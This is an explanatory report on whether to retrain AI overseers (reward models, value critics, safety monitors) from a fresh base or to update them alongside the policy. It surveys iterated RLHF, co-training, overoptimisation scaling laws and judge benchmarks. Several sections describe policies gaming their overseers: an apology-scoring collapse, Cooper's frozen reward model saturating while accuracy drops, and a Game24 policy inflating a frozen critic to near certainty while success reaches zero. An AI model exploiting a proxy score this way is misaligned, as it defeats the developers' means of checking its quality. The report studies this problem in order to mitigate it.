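# Retraining AI overseers from scratch or updating them alongside the model they oversee

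## What an overseer is and what can be restarted

Large language models learn much of their behaviour as assistants from other models. People cannot mark every answer a chat assistant produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second network to predict them, and use that network's scores instead. The assistant is the *policy*, the model that developers are training or watching. The second network is an *overseer*, a learned model whose judgement trains or checks another model.

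An overseer learns from the policy's outputs at one point in time. As training changes the policy, its outputs drift away from those examples and the overseer judges them less accurately. This loss of accuracy is called *staleness*. A developer can leave the overseer's weights unchanged (a *frozen overseer*) or retrain it. A *fresh start* trains the new overseer from a fixed pretrained base model, while a *warm start* continues from the previous overseer's weights. "From scratch" usually means a fresh start, but it often also implies other decisions unrelated to the starting weights.

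### One assistant, three kinds of overseer

A company can train a chat assistant over several *rounds*. In each round, the company collects answers from the current assistant, updates the overseer, and trains the assistant against it. Meta trained an early open chat model this way. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, named after reinforcement learning from human feedback. At each stage, Meta drew new answers from the most recent model and scored them with its best reward model at the time.

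A policy with weights $\theta$ gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. It writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action, taken in a state that consists of the prompt and all the tokens so far.

A *reward model* gives a whole answer one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its weights. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a note of which one a person preferred. The usual bridge from scores to preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out as follows:

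$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With $y_c$ for the answer the person chose and $y_r$ for the one they rejected, the loss on a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2 points above another, which means it predicts that a person will choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. If the person chooses that answer, the loss is 0.13. If they choose the other, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

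The word *critic* has two meanings. A *value critic* predicts the policy's expected return, the total reward it will go on to collect from a given state. In the assistant's case, it estimates from a half-written answer the score the finished one will receive. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early RLHF, uses these estimates to work out which tokens did better than expected. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how open-source developers largely dropped value critics after DeepSeek-R1, which used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several answers to the same prompt instead. Strong results from newer critic-based methods have since revived interest in value critics. A *critique model*, by contrast, writes its feedback in words. Lambert describes a related method, LLM-as-a-judge, in which a developer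 prompts a language model to compare two answers, explain its reasoning and name a winner.

A *monitor* flags harmful or unwanted inputs or outputs, usually after release. The company might run one on every user prompt and every assistant answer. Lambert gives WildGuard and Llama Guard as examples of such filters. A monitor need not be used to train the policy, but the policy it checks still changes with each release, so the company faces the same decision about where to restart.

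### The policy's objective and how it goes wrong

Once the company has a reward model, it trains the assistant to raise the expected score while staying near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the assistant as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

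The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and in the direction used here it grows large when the policy often writes answers that the reference would hardly ever write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the training code subtracts $\beta \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ from the score of each sampled answer.

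The penalty is there because the reward model is a proxy, and optimising hard against a proxy exposes its mistakes. In *overoptimisation*, the policy's score from the overseer rises while its true quality falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologised more and more, and the run collapsed.

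Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller proxies (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

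$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are fitted constants (the latter unrelated to the penalty coefficient). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1$. Beyond it the proxy score keeps climbing and the gold score declines. The KL penalty did not move this curve in their experiments. It made the policy stop earlier along it, much as ending the run sooner would have done, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. If that holds generally, a penalty can keep the assistant out of the region where the reward model is wrong but cannot make the reward model right there. Only new training can.

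The decline can begin very early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy reward rose from -0.350 to -0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. The KL divergence was then under 0.01, so the policy had barely moved by the usual measure. Not every imperfect proxy produces a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviours that optimisation selects.

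Training a reward model on more data lets it withstand more optimisation, but only slightly more. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Keeping the two terms balanced means that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 extra units of KL. Their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit the logarithmic dependence on data. The derivation assumes that the choice of which answers to compare carries no information about their true reward. Later rounds of labelling deliberately break this assumption, because the company compares answers from a policy already optimised against earlier reward models. Aouad and colleagues leave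 such adaptive collection to future work, so their bound does not show how much a second round of labels would help compared with a larger first round.

### One round as an algorithm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the case for repeating the cycle. Policy training moves the assistant's answers away from those in the preference data, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything it has seen; labels on the new answers bring them back within its training distribution. Adapted from their algorithm, with the overseer's starting weights as an explicit step, round $k$ runs like this:

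1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the current policy $\pi_{k-1}$.
2. Get a preference label for each pair from people, or from a gold reward model standing in for them.
3. Build the training set $\mathcal{D}_k$ from the new comparisons alone, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample across rounds.
4. Set the overseer's starting weights, either to the base model with a new scoring head or to the previous overseer's weights $\phi_{k-1}$.
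5. Train the overseer on $\mathcal{D}_k$ with the Bradley-Terry loss.
6. Set the policy's starting weights, then train it on the overseer's scores with the KL penalty to obtain $\pi_k$.

Wolf and colleagues varied steps 3 and 6 but held step 4 fixed, since every reward model in their study started from the same base. They also tried combining the reward models from all rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. In those variants, the policy trained against a combination of old and new reward models, even though each one had started fresh. A reward model's starting weights alone therefore do not determine how much earlier rounds influence the policy.

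### Four choices behind "from scratch"

"From scratch" refers to the overseer's *starting weights*, though these are almost never all random. Retraining normally starts from a pretrained language model with a new scoring head, a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into one number. Gao and colleagues added such a head to GPT-3 models. Wolf and colleagues used small Pythia models in which only the head started with random weights. A restarted overseer therefore keeps the base model's English ability and whatever that model learned about good and bad answers, but loses everything its predecessor learned from earlier preference training.

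With either set of starting weights, the company can train on only the latest round's comparisons or on *cumulative data*, the labelled data from all rounds so far. Wolf and colleagues note that the compute needed to train on cumulative data grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

An overseer can be updated anywhere from once per round to many times within a single policy training run, and the latter is called *co-training*. Value critics are updated often. Wei and colleagues, for example, updated the critic once for every policy update in their mathematics experiments. *Value as Memory* (2026), a paper on robot control, warns that a critic trained on periodically refreshed data can go stale between refreshes. But frequent updates limit the choice of starting weights, because retraining the overseer from scratch at every policy step is rarely practical.

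The last choice is whether the overseer and policy share weights. *Le Critique* (2026) describes the typical value critic in RLHF as a copy of the language model with a scalar head. The copy starts from the same weights but is then updated separately, so a developer can restart it alone. When a single network both writes and judges answers, resetting the overseer also resets the policy.

Published comparisons often change more than one of these at once. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two value models that tracked three policies as the policies trained on mathematics problems. One value model was updated continually from its own latest weights, on the policy's evolving trajectory. The other was retrained from scratch at every step on all the rollouts that had been set aside. The continually updated model was better at predicting which prompts the current policy would solve,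 with a ranking score (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.83 to 0.90 against 0.70 to 0.76. The retrained model was better at predicting which of two versions of the policy would do better on the same prompt, with 79% to 88% accuracy against 55% to 68%. Because the two models differed in training data as well as starting weights, these results don't isolate the effect of a warm start. The continually updated model's lead in AUC is probably due in part to memory of prompts, since its score dropped to between 0.51 and 0.56 on prompts it had never met. The retrained model was not included in that test.

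### Two kinds of moving target

Value critics and reward models go stale for different reasons, and a result about one need not carry over to the other.

Suppose a user asks the assistant for a short program, and a working program earns a reward of 1. In the first round the assistant succeeds one time in five, so the correct value for that prompt is 0.2. By the fourth round it succeeds four times in five, so the correct value is 0.8 and the old training label is wrong, even though the prompt is the same. Lambert distinguishes value functions by the fact that their targets come from the current policy's own outputs and change as the policy changes. Old data can therefore make a value function inaccurate, unless something in its input identifies the policy the data came from. The model that Zhang and colleagues propose receives 256 examples of the policy's recent successes and failures alongside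 the prompt, so it can follow a changing policy without any change to its weights.

Suppose that in the first round a labeller preferred a plain explanation of a tax rule to a rambling one. That judgement still holds in the fourth round, but the assistant no longer writes either kind of answer. It now produces polished, confident explanations that the reward model has never had to tell apart. The correct answer for a reward model, which is what people prefer, mostly stays the same while its inputs change, though labellers may change their standards or receive new instructions. Monitors are similar, since a harmful request remains harmful whichever version of the assistant receives it, unless the company rewrites its rules.

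A stale value critic also does different damage from a stale reward model. The critic predicts rewards poorly, but the reward itself is still correct. Wei and colleagues explain that PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, for how much it relies on the critic's predictions instead of the actual rewards. At $\lambda = 1$, a bad critic only makes learning noisier, but at lower values its errors also bias the policy's updates. No such setting exists for a stale reward model, because the policy is trained to raise that model's score.

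Old labels generally remain usable for training a reward model or a monitor. Earlier rounds can influence the new overseer in two separate ways, through its starting weights and through its training data.

| | Latest round's data only | Cumulative data |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh start** | No earlier weights or labels. The past comes in only through the policy, which earlier overseers shaped and which wrote the new answers. | Earlier labels, which the overseer learns again alongside the new ones. Errors that existed only in the old weights disappear; errors in the labels return. |
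| **Warm start** | Earlier weights, with their skills and their mistakes, but no old labels to refresh the skills. | Earlier weights and earlier labels. The overseer trains again on comparisons that already shaped it. |

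## Retraining from the same base model each round

Retraining from the same base model repeats the same training procedure each round and changes only the data. The developer trains the saved base model and a new scoring head on the round's labels, then tests the new overseer on comparisons held out of training. The developer usually also has to shift and rescale the new overseer's scores, because the new head may use a different scale from the old one. The developer can then archive or delete the old overseer.

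Suppose that in round three a batch of careless labels taught the reward model to prefer long answers, and the company deletes the batch and retrains. If it retrains from the base model, the new reward model is not trained on those labels, so any remaining preference for long answers must come from the base model or from other comparisons. If it continues from the existing weights, the preference remains until new training overwrites it, and the company has no simple way to tell when that has happened. However, if the company has to delete good labels, for instance because a customer withdraws consent, retraining from the base model loses whatever the reward model learned only from those labels.

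### What early systems did

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, Ziegler and colleagues restarted their reward model many times within a single policy run. They trained it once before policy training began and 19 more times as human labels came in during the run. Each time, they put a new random linear layer on top of the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far, which in this report's terms is a fresh start on cumulative data. The policy kept its weights throughout, so it had to adapt to a new reward model 19 times. To stop the rewards from jumping in scale at each change, they normalised every reward model to mean zero and variance one on the original model's outputs.

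In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues separated labelling from training. They sent a large batch of comparisons to labellers, retrained on all the data collected so far, and then sent the next batch. Their reward models started from a model already fine-tuned to write summaries, with a randomly initialized head on top. The paper gives this starting point for its reward models in general and doesn't say what happened to the weights between batches, though the most natural reading is that each round started fresh.

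*Llama 2* is less clear about what each new reward model started from. Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would know what the chat model knows, since a reward model that knew less might reward hallucinations. The paper does not specify which checkpoint Meta used each round, or whether any reward model reused the previous one's weights. If Meta used the newest chat checkpoint each time, the starting point changed every round and had already been trained against the previous reward model. That reward model's mistakes could then reach the next one through the chat model, even if Meta never copied weights between reward models.

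None of the three papers reports a comparison between fresh and warm starts. They describe what developers did but give no evidence that it was the better choice.

### Four rounds of fresh starts

Wolf and colleagues measured how overoptimisation changed over several rounds of retraining from the same base model. They took their simulated labeller from Coste and colleagues' *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which had taken it from Gao and colleagues. The labeller is much larger than the reward models that learn from it, which is meant to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a small network to capture fully.

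The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the simulated labeller 7 billion. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the labeller chose between the two answers to each. Wolf and colleagues then trained a reward model on those choices for five passes and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 instructions it had not trained on. Each seed took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100, plus about 18 hours of scoring by the labeller, which helps explain why the models are small by current standards.

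After a single round, the true score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200 nats (the unit of KL when logarithms are natural). By the fourth round, every method of retraining the reward model kept the true score positive at that distance, provided the policy restarted each round. The gap between the reward model's scores and the labeller's also narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement came by round three, after which it began to level off. Some overoptimisation remained after round four whichever options Wolf and colleagues chose.

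Average scores understate the remaining difference between the reward functions. Two reward functions can agree on the average answer but disagree about the highest-scoring ones, which policy training pushes the model toward. Wolf and colleagues therefore put both sets of scores on a common scale and compared their whole distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic whose true value is zero when the distributions are identical. Within each round, the discrepancy first fell and then rose.

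This happened because the policy restarted each round from its original weights, while the reward model's labels came from answers by the previous round's finished policy. During training, the new policy moved towards those answers, where the reward model was accurate, and then past them. Retraining widened the range of answers the reward model could judge accurately, but the policy reached the limit of that range too. The rise was steepest in round one, so later reward models failed less sharply.

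### More labels or older labels?

Wolf and colleagues tested the latest round's comparisons alone, an equally large sample from all rounds, and the concatenated comparisons from all rounds. Concatenation gave the highest true scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling across rounds did slightly better than using only the latest comparisons. A variant of sampling in which each prompt appeared exactly once helped a little between 100 and 250 nats.

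Most of the concatenated set's advantage seems to come from having four times as much data. By round four it held 4,000 comparisons, while the other two sets held 1,000 each. When the sizes were equal, mixing in old comparisons made only a small difference. The experiment therefore gives little support for the idea that old labels are valuable because they are old, perhaps by training the reward model on failures that the current policy no longer shows. Wolf and colleagues also attribute the advantage to the amount of data, citing the earlier finding that larger training sets reduce overoptimisation.

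The amount of training also differed. With 32 comparisons to a batch and five passes over the data, the round-four reward model received roughly 625 weight updates when trained on the concatenated data and 156 when trained on the latest data alone. Those were its only preference updates, because it had restarted from the base model. A warm-started reward model that trained only on each new set of 1,000 comparisons would also have received about 625 updates by round four. Comparing that model with the fresh start on concatenated data would hold the number of labels and updates equal and leave the order of training as the main difference. Wolf and colleagues never warm-start a reward model, so their results don't show whether fresh starts are better or worse than warm ones.

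### Bringing back the old reward models

Concatenation carries the past forward as labels. Wolf and colleagues also carried it forward by combining the old reward models with the new one. Besides an ensemble that averages the models' scores, they tried worst-case optimisation, which takes the lowest score on the theory that an answer which fools one reward model will probably not fool them all. Weight averaging merges the models into a single network:

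$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tilde{\phi}_i$$

where $\tilde{\phi}_i$ are the weights of the reward model from round $i$. The merged network costs no more to run than one reward model. An ensemble in round 50 would need 50 of them in memory.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither the mean ensemble nor weight averaging clearly beat the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, the ensemble and worst-case optimisation improved substantially and by round four came close to concatenation. Wolf and colleagues take this to mean that combining models helps once each model is expressive enough. They may be right, but they tested only two sizes, both tiny, and the trend may not continue at the sizes companies use.

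These ensembles may help less than ordinary ones. Members of an ordinary ensemble usually train on similar data and make different random errors, which partly cancel. Here, each member trained on a different policy's answers. The round-one model was trained on nothing like the round-four answers, so its scores for them are unreliable, and averaging them in can dilute the scores of the one member with relevant training.

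### The reset that was tested

The paper's abstract describes reinitialising from the base policy as robust. This applies only to the policy, though a reader looking for evidence about overseers could easily take it as a general endorsement of starting fresh.

Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for the policy in each round: its original fine-tuned weights, the weights it had reached at the end of the previous round, and a blend of the two most recent positions,

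$$\theta_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

where $\eta$ sets how far the start moves towards the last trained policy. Restarting from the original weights did best, as Bai and colleagues had done in 2022 with an early Anthropic assistant. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two and never recovered. Their average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, although policies that restarted improved every round with reward models trained on data sampled in the same way. The blended start improved steadily, and more so with the larger reward model, but could not rescue the seeds that had overoptimised badly.

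The damage came from a process that an overseer does not go through. Training a policy to raise a flawed score teaches it habits that exploit the flaw. The policy also loses entropy, meaning that it concentrates on a narrow range of answers and stops producing alternatives that could help it improve. A reward model trains on labels. It can pick up bad habits from them that may be hard to lose, but it isn't optimised against a proxy in the same way, and it does not generate its own training data. Policy resets therefore can't show whether an overseer that keeps its weights gets stuck, which has to be tested separately.

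### Whether the rounds converge

A developer might hope that repeated retraining eventually reaches a reward model that needs no more of it. Wolf and colleagues describe what that would mean by borrowing from *performative prediction*, the theory of models whose use changes the data they later face. Training a policy against a reward model with weights $\phi$ produces some distribution of prompts and answers, $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$. The reward model $\phi^*$ is stable if

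$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. In other words, if the company optimises a policy against $\phi^*$, collects labels on the results and retrains, it gets $\phi^*$ back.

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining converges quickly to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point) and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that the last condition generally fails, because a slight change in a reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy. The convexity condition also fails for neural networks, which matters more here because training on a strongly convex loss finds the same lowest point wherever it starts. A fresh start and a warm start would then produce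 the same overseer if both trained to completion, so the theorem covers only cases where the choice of starting weights makes no difference.

### The cost of retraining on everything

Because each cumulative retraining covers every round so far, the total cost over a whole project grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. With $n$ new labels per round and $k$ rounds, one pass per round over all the data processes

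$$n + 2n + \dots + kn \;=\; n\,\frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

examples, against $nk$ for training on new data only. Wolf's four rounds of 1,000 comparisons come to 10,000 examples against 4,000, which hardly matters. With 4,000 labels a round and 50 rounds, the totals are 5.1 million and 200,000, a ratio of 25.5. Five passes per round instead of one would multiply both totals by five and leave the ratio alone.

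Even multiplied by 25, the compute needed for each round is modest. Suppose a reward model has 7 billion parameters and each comparison averages 1,000 tokens, including the prompt and both answers. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 5.1 million comparisons need around $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A data-centre GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in about 150 hours, against 6 hours for new data only. Collecting the 200,000 new labels would take people more than 3,300 hours, even at an optimistic one minute each. For a company that pays human labellers once a round, compute is therefore a weak argument against retraining from the base model on cumulative data.

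The argument gets stronger when models supply the labels, because labels are then cheap and $n$ can be very large. It also gets stronger with more frequent updates. In round 50, the overseer has to train on 200,000 comparisons before policy training can resume, whereas an update on only the new data needs 4,000. A company can absorb that wait once a round, but not every few hundred policy steps.

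Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds brings the total back to $nk$, but Wolf and colleagues found lower scores with this approach. A warm start reduces the total only if the developer also leaves out old data. If the developer keeps the old weights but still trains on all the old data, the number of examples is the same, and the same network trains on the earliest labels 50 times, which causes other problems.

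### Restarting from a newer base model

Over 50 rounds, the base model will probably go out of date. A developer who starts fresh each round can easily replace it by loading the new model and training it on the same labels. A warm start ties the overseer to its old architecture, because weights from one network generally can't be loaded into another of a different shape. A developer who has warm-started for years must give up the inherited weights to switch. They can still train the new model on the old labels, but they can't average weights from before and after the switch.

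Size is one reason to expect an improvement. Wolf and colleagues' 160-million-parameter reward models consistently outperformed their 70-million-parameter ones, in line with earlier findings that larger reward models are harder to exploit. But a newer model is not always larger, and developers build new models mainly for work such as writing code or carrying out long tasks. The ability to do a task is related to the ability to judge others' attempts at it, but the two may be only weakly related where no one can check the answer.

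In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement of that kind. They asked ten AI safety researchers to use a five-point scale to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers worked alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. The models had to pick the preferred proposal in each pair, and guessing would be right half the time.

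The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 and was among the strongest models on general tests of agents, yet it scored near chance, as did GPT-5.6 Sol.

These samples are small. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models against each other, and a score somewhat under 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges worse than chance. The results do rule out, at least on this task, the assumption that a newer and more capable model will judge at an expert's level without being shown how. The human standard is also uncertain, since the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and agreed with each other just 53% of the time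 before discussing.

Some of the models' errors look more like habits than gaps in knowledge. When two proposals answered the same research question, models tended to favor the one that followed the question more closely, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though this test covered only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. If training models to be obedient assistants causes them to favor proposals that follow the question closely, a newer assistant could have a stronger form of this habit.

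A developer would fine-tune the new model on the company's own labels before using it as an overseer, but Baig and colleagues did not fine-tune any models. The closest they came was showing models some of the researchers' preferences as examples in the prompt, together with the scoring rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 48% with the rubric alone to 54% with the examples added, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggested that they had often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Training on thousands of labels may work much better than reading a few, but the experiment gives no direct evidence either way.

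Newer models do improve on a related skill. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models with human experts on experimental research, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra set a new record on it. Mowshowitz suspects that TasteVal measures experimental design more than taste, and that leaked test material may have inflated the score. Even without these problems, the record would not show that Astra is good at judging proposals it did not write.

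The safest way to change the base model is to train the old and new base models on the same cumulative labels and compare them on the same held-out answers from the current policy. If the company changes the base model and adds a round of labels at the same time, it can't tell which change caused an improvement, or whether better labels made up for a base model that produces a worse judge.

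## Updating the overseer during policy training

An overseer can become outdated well before a round ends, as the reward models did in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Co-training keeps the overseer current by training it on answers the policy has just written. People can't label answers that fast, so the labels have to come from a program or another model. The updates are also too frequent to retrain the overseer from scratch each time, so co-training usually uses a warm start.

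### One policy step, one reward model step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) co-trains a reward model with a policy that solves mathematics problems. A checking program could supply the reward instead, by extracting the final answer from the policy's text and comparing it with a reference answer. Such programs are reliable when they accept an answer, but they often reject correct ones. Of 1,098 labelled answers, the checker Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 were correct (96% precision). But it accepted only 63% of the 549 correct answers (its recall), largely because it rejects answers in unexpected formats. A learned reward model handles odd formats better, but a policy can exploit it. Cooper therefore trains the policy on the reward model's scores and the reward model on the checker's verdicts.

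The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer. Hong and colleagues built it from a mathematics model with a new scoring head, and trained it before the run on 58,700 answers from 11 language models. Each step of the run then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem.
2. The reward model scores them, and GRPO makes the answers that scored above their group's average more likely.
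3. The training code picks, at random, one answer that the checker accepts. This is the positive example.
4. An assistant language model rewrites that answer so that it reaches a wrong result, and tries again if the checker doesn't mark the result as wrong. This is the negative example.
5. The reward model takes an update on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and carries its new weights into the next step.

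Step 4 makes negatives by altering correct answers, even though the policy writes plenty of wrong ones itself, because 204 of the 738 answers that Math-Verify rejected were right. About 28% of negatives taken straight from its rejections would therefore have the wrong label. The drawback is that the reward model hardly ever trains on the policy's own wrong answers, including whatever kind is currently earning undeserved scores. It learns the policy's current style only from correct answers and altered copies of them.

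Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with the same reward model left frozen and with the checker alone. These are the accuracies (%) for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before training | Checker alone | Frozen reward model | Co-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.10 | 76.44 | 30.78 | 77.02 |
| SVAMP | 84.60 | 87.26 | 72.04 | 87.65 |
| MATH500 | 54.63 | 57.55 | 29.70 | 58.05 |
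| OlympiadBench (English) | 20.17 | 23.33 | 1.43 | 23.22 |
| Math Odyssey | 39.33 | 42.83 | 11.89 | 44.17 |

(The paper prints an average of 38.91 for the frozen reward model, but the five scores average 29.17.) With the frozen reward model, the policy improved at first. Around step 120, its MATH500 accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52%, while its average reward jumped to nearly 1.0, the maximum. With the co-trained reward model, rewards stayed around 0.5. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct followed the same pattern. Its MATH500 accuracy started at 29.58%, then fell to 20.70% with the frozen reward model and rose to 34.88% with the co-trained one.

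Cooper's lead over the checker alone is far smaller, averaging about half a point for each policy, which could easily be chance variation between runs. Updating therefore rescued the reward model, but on problems with reference answers the developer could have done nearly as well with the checker alone. The result would matter more on tasks where a checker can confirm some good answers but is too unreliable to provide the whole reward.

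Hong and colleagues tested the reward model throughout the run on VerifyBench, a fixed set of labelled answers, to see whether constant updates were damaging it. Its accuracy stayed at about 89.7%, varying by less than half a point. This is good evidence against forgetting, but it is little help in detecting staleness. A frozen model's accuracy on a fixed test can't change, so the frozen reward model must have stayed at its initial 89.42% even as the policy trained against it collapsed. Detecting staleness requires newly labelled answers from the current policy.

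### When the policy climbs its own critic

A stale value critic normally does limited damage because the true reward still enters the policy's update. Training the policy to raise the critic's prediction directly removes that protection. Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained a policy this way in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*. A flow language model starts from random noise, refines all the words of its answer together over many steps (64 in most of these experiments), and turns the result into text only at the end. The half-refined states are continuous numbers, so gradients can pass from a critic back into the policy. The critic estimates the probability that a half-refined answer will turn out correct, and training adjusts the policy's weights to raise that estimate.

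Han and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 and a program can check the result exactly. The policy had 105 million parameters. The critic was a copy of the policy's network with a small value head on top. Before reinforcement learning began, they trained both the copy and the head on the policy's results. During reinforcement learning, they froze the copy and refitted only the head after every policy step.

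With the head frozen too, the policy improved briefly and then exploited the critic. Between iterations 250 and 1,500, the critic's average prediction rose from about 3 logits (a 95% chance of success) to over 80 (near certainty), while true success on the same batches fell from 78% to 0%. Accuracy on held-out puzzles started at 44.0%, peaked at 49.3% and ended at 0.5%. With refitting, the critic's predictions stayed in a realistic range, and accuracy peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%. Training the frozen critic on more data beforehand did not prevent the collapse.

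The refits that made this difference were small. In each iteration, the head took two updates, each on 64 states drawn from a store of the latest 16,384. Only 32 new states arrived per iteration, so the store covered the last 512 iterations, about a third of the run. The head therefore always learned from a mixture of older and newer policies. Every ten iterations, the training code measured how well the critic ranked successes above failures among the 256 newest states. If its AUC fell below 0.9, the head took eight extra updates before the next policy update. Unlike VerifyBench in the Cooper experiment, this test uses the policy's recent outputs, so it can detect a critic that is becoming less accurate as the policy changes.

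Updating more of the critic made the result worse. When Han and colleagues trained the copied network along with the head, accuracy peaked at 49.7% and ended at 49.3%. The policy lost most of the improvement it had gained from refitting the head alone, though it didn't collapse. The researchers had frozen the copy partly because retraining it after every step would keep changing the policy's target. Frequent updates can therefore help even when most of the overseer's weights stay fixed.

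The critic's starting weights mattered as well. In one variant, Han and colleagues copied the policy's network but did not fine-tune the copy before reinforcement learning, and accuracy peaked at 51.7% and ended at 13.4%. In another, the critic's network started from random weights, and the policy never exceeded its starting accuracy and ended at 4.1%. Refitting a small head could not make up for an underlying network that predicted outcomes poorly. These variants compare starting weights only for the first overseer in a run, when there is no earlier overseer to inherit from.

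Han and colleagues also swapped critics partway through training. One critic averages the network's readings over the whole answer and then makes a prediction, while the other makes a prediction at every position and averages those. The two were equally accurate on a fixed policy, but the policies trained with them reached 51.2% and 58.2% on Game24, respectively. When the researchers swapped the critics at iteration 250, each run ended at the level of its new critic. A policy can evidently adapt to a new overseer mid-run. But the swap came early, while the two policies were still similar, so an overseer that stayed in place longer might have a more lasting effect.

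### Getting labels fast enough

Cooper and the Game24 critic both needed only a verdict on the finished answer. Feedback on each step of an answer is harder to keep current, because someone or something has to label the steps. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, put the cost of estimating step labels automatically at about ten times as many sampled answers as labelling only the outcome. Their method, PRIME, avoids step labels by using a second language model $\pi_\phi$ as the reward model and defining the reward for each token as

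$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

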